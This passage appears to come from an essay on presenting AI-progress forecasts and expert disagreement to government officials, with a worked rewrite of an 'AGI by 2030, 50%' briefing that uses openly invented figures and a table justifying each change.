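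AI 2027 gives its uncertainty in supplements, which far fewer people will have read than the title. The specific year probably attracted many readers, but the report could have kept it and still printed the range next to it on the first page. The IPCC experiments support this placement, since numbers helped more in the sentence than in a separate table.

### How two official reports present disagreement

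The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, handles disagreement mainly by describing it. Its summary says that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. A shortage of data or energy could cause a slowdown, for example, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration. The chapters on particular risks list gaps in the evidence, and the one on loss of control acknowledges that experts differ greatly about how likely it is.

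The British scenarios start from nearly the same three paths but turn them into five detailed worlds, so an official can see more easily what each would mean for hospitals or tax revenue. However, the scenarios don't show where the experts disagreed. A reader of Take-Off can't tell whether most of the people consulted thought it a serious prospect or only a useful test.

The Government Office for Science gave the five scenarios no likelihoods, but its key findings use probability terms without defining them on a scale. For example, AI systems in 2030 "will likely" be more autonomous, and the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to" stay highly concentrated. British intelligence analysts already have a scale that defines "likely" as 55% to 75%. The Office could have used it for these findings without assigning likelihoods to the scenarios.

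When experts disagree about a forecast, Sarma and colleagues suggest identifying whether they disagree about facts, theories or values. Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. A factual dispute, such as one over what AI can do today, calls for better tests. A theoretical dispute, such as one over whether AI research can accelerate without more chips, may call for an experiment. More evidence will not settle a dispute about values, such as how much risk is acceptable, and that decision is the minister's responsibility.

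### Rewriting "AGI by 2030, 50%"

Suppose an official receives that line in December 2026 while deciding whether to recruit a permanent AI emergency team. It doesn't define AGI or mention the team. A better briefing might read as follows, with every figure invented:

> The decision is whether to start recruiting a permanent AI emergency team now or in two years. Recruitment and training take two years. Twelve forecasters estimated when a company will first have an AI system that does most economically valuable desk work at least as well as people do, whether or not it releases the system. On average, they give a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2040. If recruitment starts now, there is a 30% chance that such a system will exist before the team is ready. If it starts in two years, the chance is 50%. The forecasters began with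 measured trends in software tasks and adjusted them by judgement. The evidence is weak, because those trends may not hold for other work, and similar forecasts have moved by several years within twelve months. The forecasters mainly disagree about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without many more chips. Six think it can and put the chance of such a system by the end of 2030 at about 75%, while the six who doubt it put the chance at about 25%. If an independent evaluator finds by June 2027 that AI has tripled the pace of research at any company, the average estimate for the end of 2028 will rise to about 45%. Otherwise it will fall to about 25%.

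The most important change is the comparison in the third paragraph. The original 50% is the chance that the AI arrives before a team recruited two years late. It doesn't show that the delay adds 20 points to this risk, or that even an immediate start has a 30% chance of being too late. That 30% risk strengthens the case for an interim team.

The fifth paragraph shows that none of the twelve forecasters believes the headline figure, which gives the official a reason to ask which side has the better argument. The last paragraph gives the official a date for revisiting the decision. If the finding has a 25% chance of occurring, the weighted average of that paragraph's two figures is 30%, as it should be.

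| Change | Reason | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the decision first | The reader sees at once why the estimate matters | Professional judgement, including the American interviews |
| Describe the system instead of writing "AGI" | People use different definitions | Mostly judgement; in the 2009 experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability for a vague event than for a precise one |
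| Give percentages, not words alone | Readers interpret the same word differently | Experiments with the public on climate statements |
| Show a spread of dates | One date hides the chance of an early arrival | Judgement; experiments find that numerical ranges cost little trust, but they tested present-day statistics |
| State the method and the weakness of the evidence separately from the probability | A reader could confuse low confidence with low probability | Professional standards in intelligence |
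| Report both camps | An average can hide a split | Judgement |
| Name a finding that would change the estimate | The official knows when to reconsider | Professional standards in intelligence |
| Compare two start dates | The official can see what a delay costs | Judgement, including RAND's advice on conditional forecasts |

The experiments support only part of this advice. They show that adding numbers to words helps, but the Illinois study had no group that saw only numbers, so it can't show whether the briefing should also call 30% "unlikely". The argument should still make sense if a minister's office removes the percentages. It would then say that a two-year delay makes it considerably more likely that the AI will arrive before the team.

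A department could test the whole rewrite cheaply by randomly assigning officials to read either the original line or the briefing, then asking both groups what they would do about the team and what they took the forecast to mean. The longer version might improve officials' understanding without changing any decisions, or busy officials might stop reading after the second paragraph.
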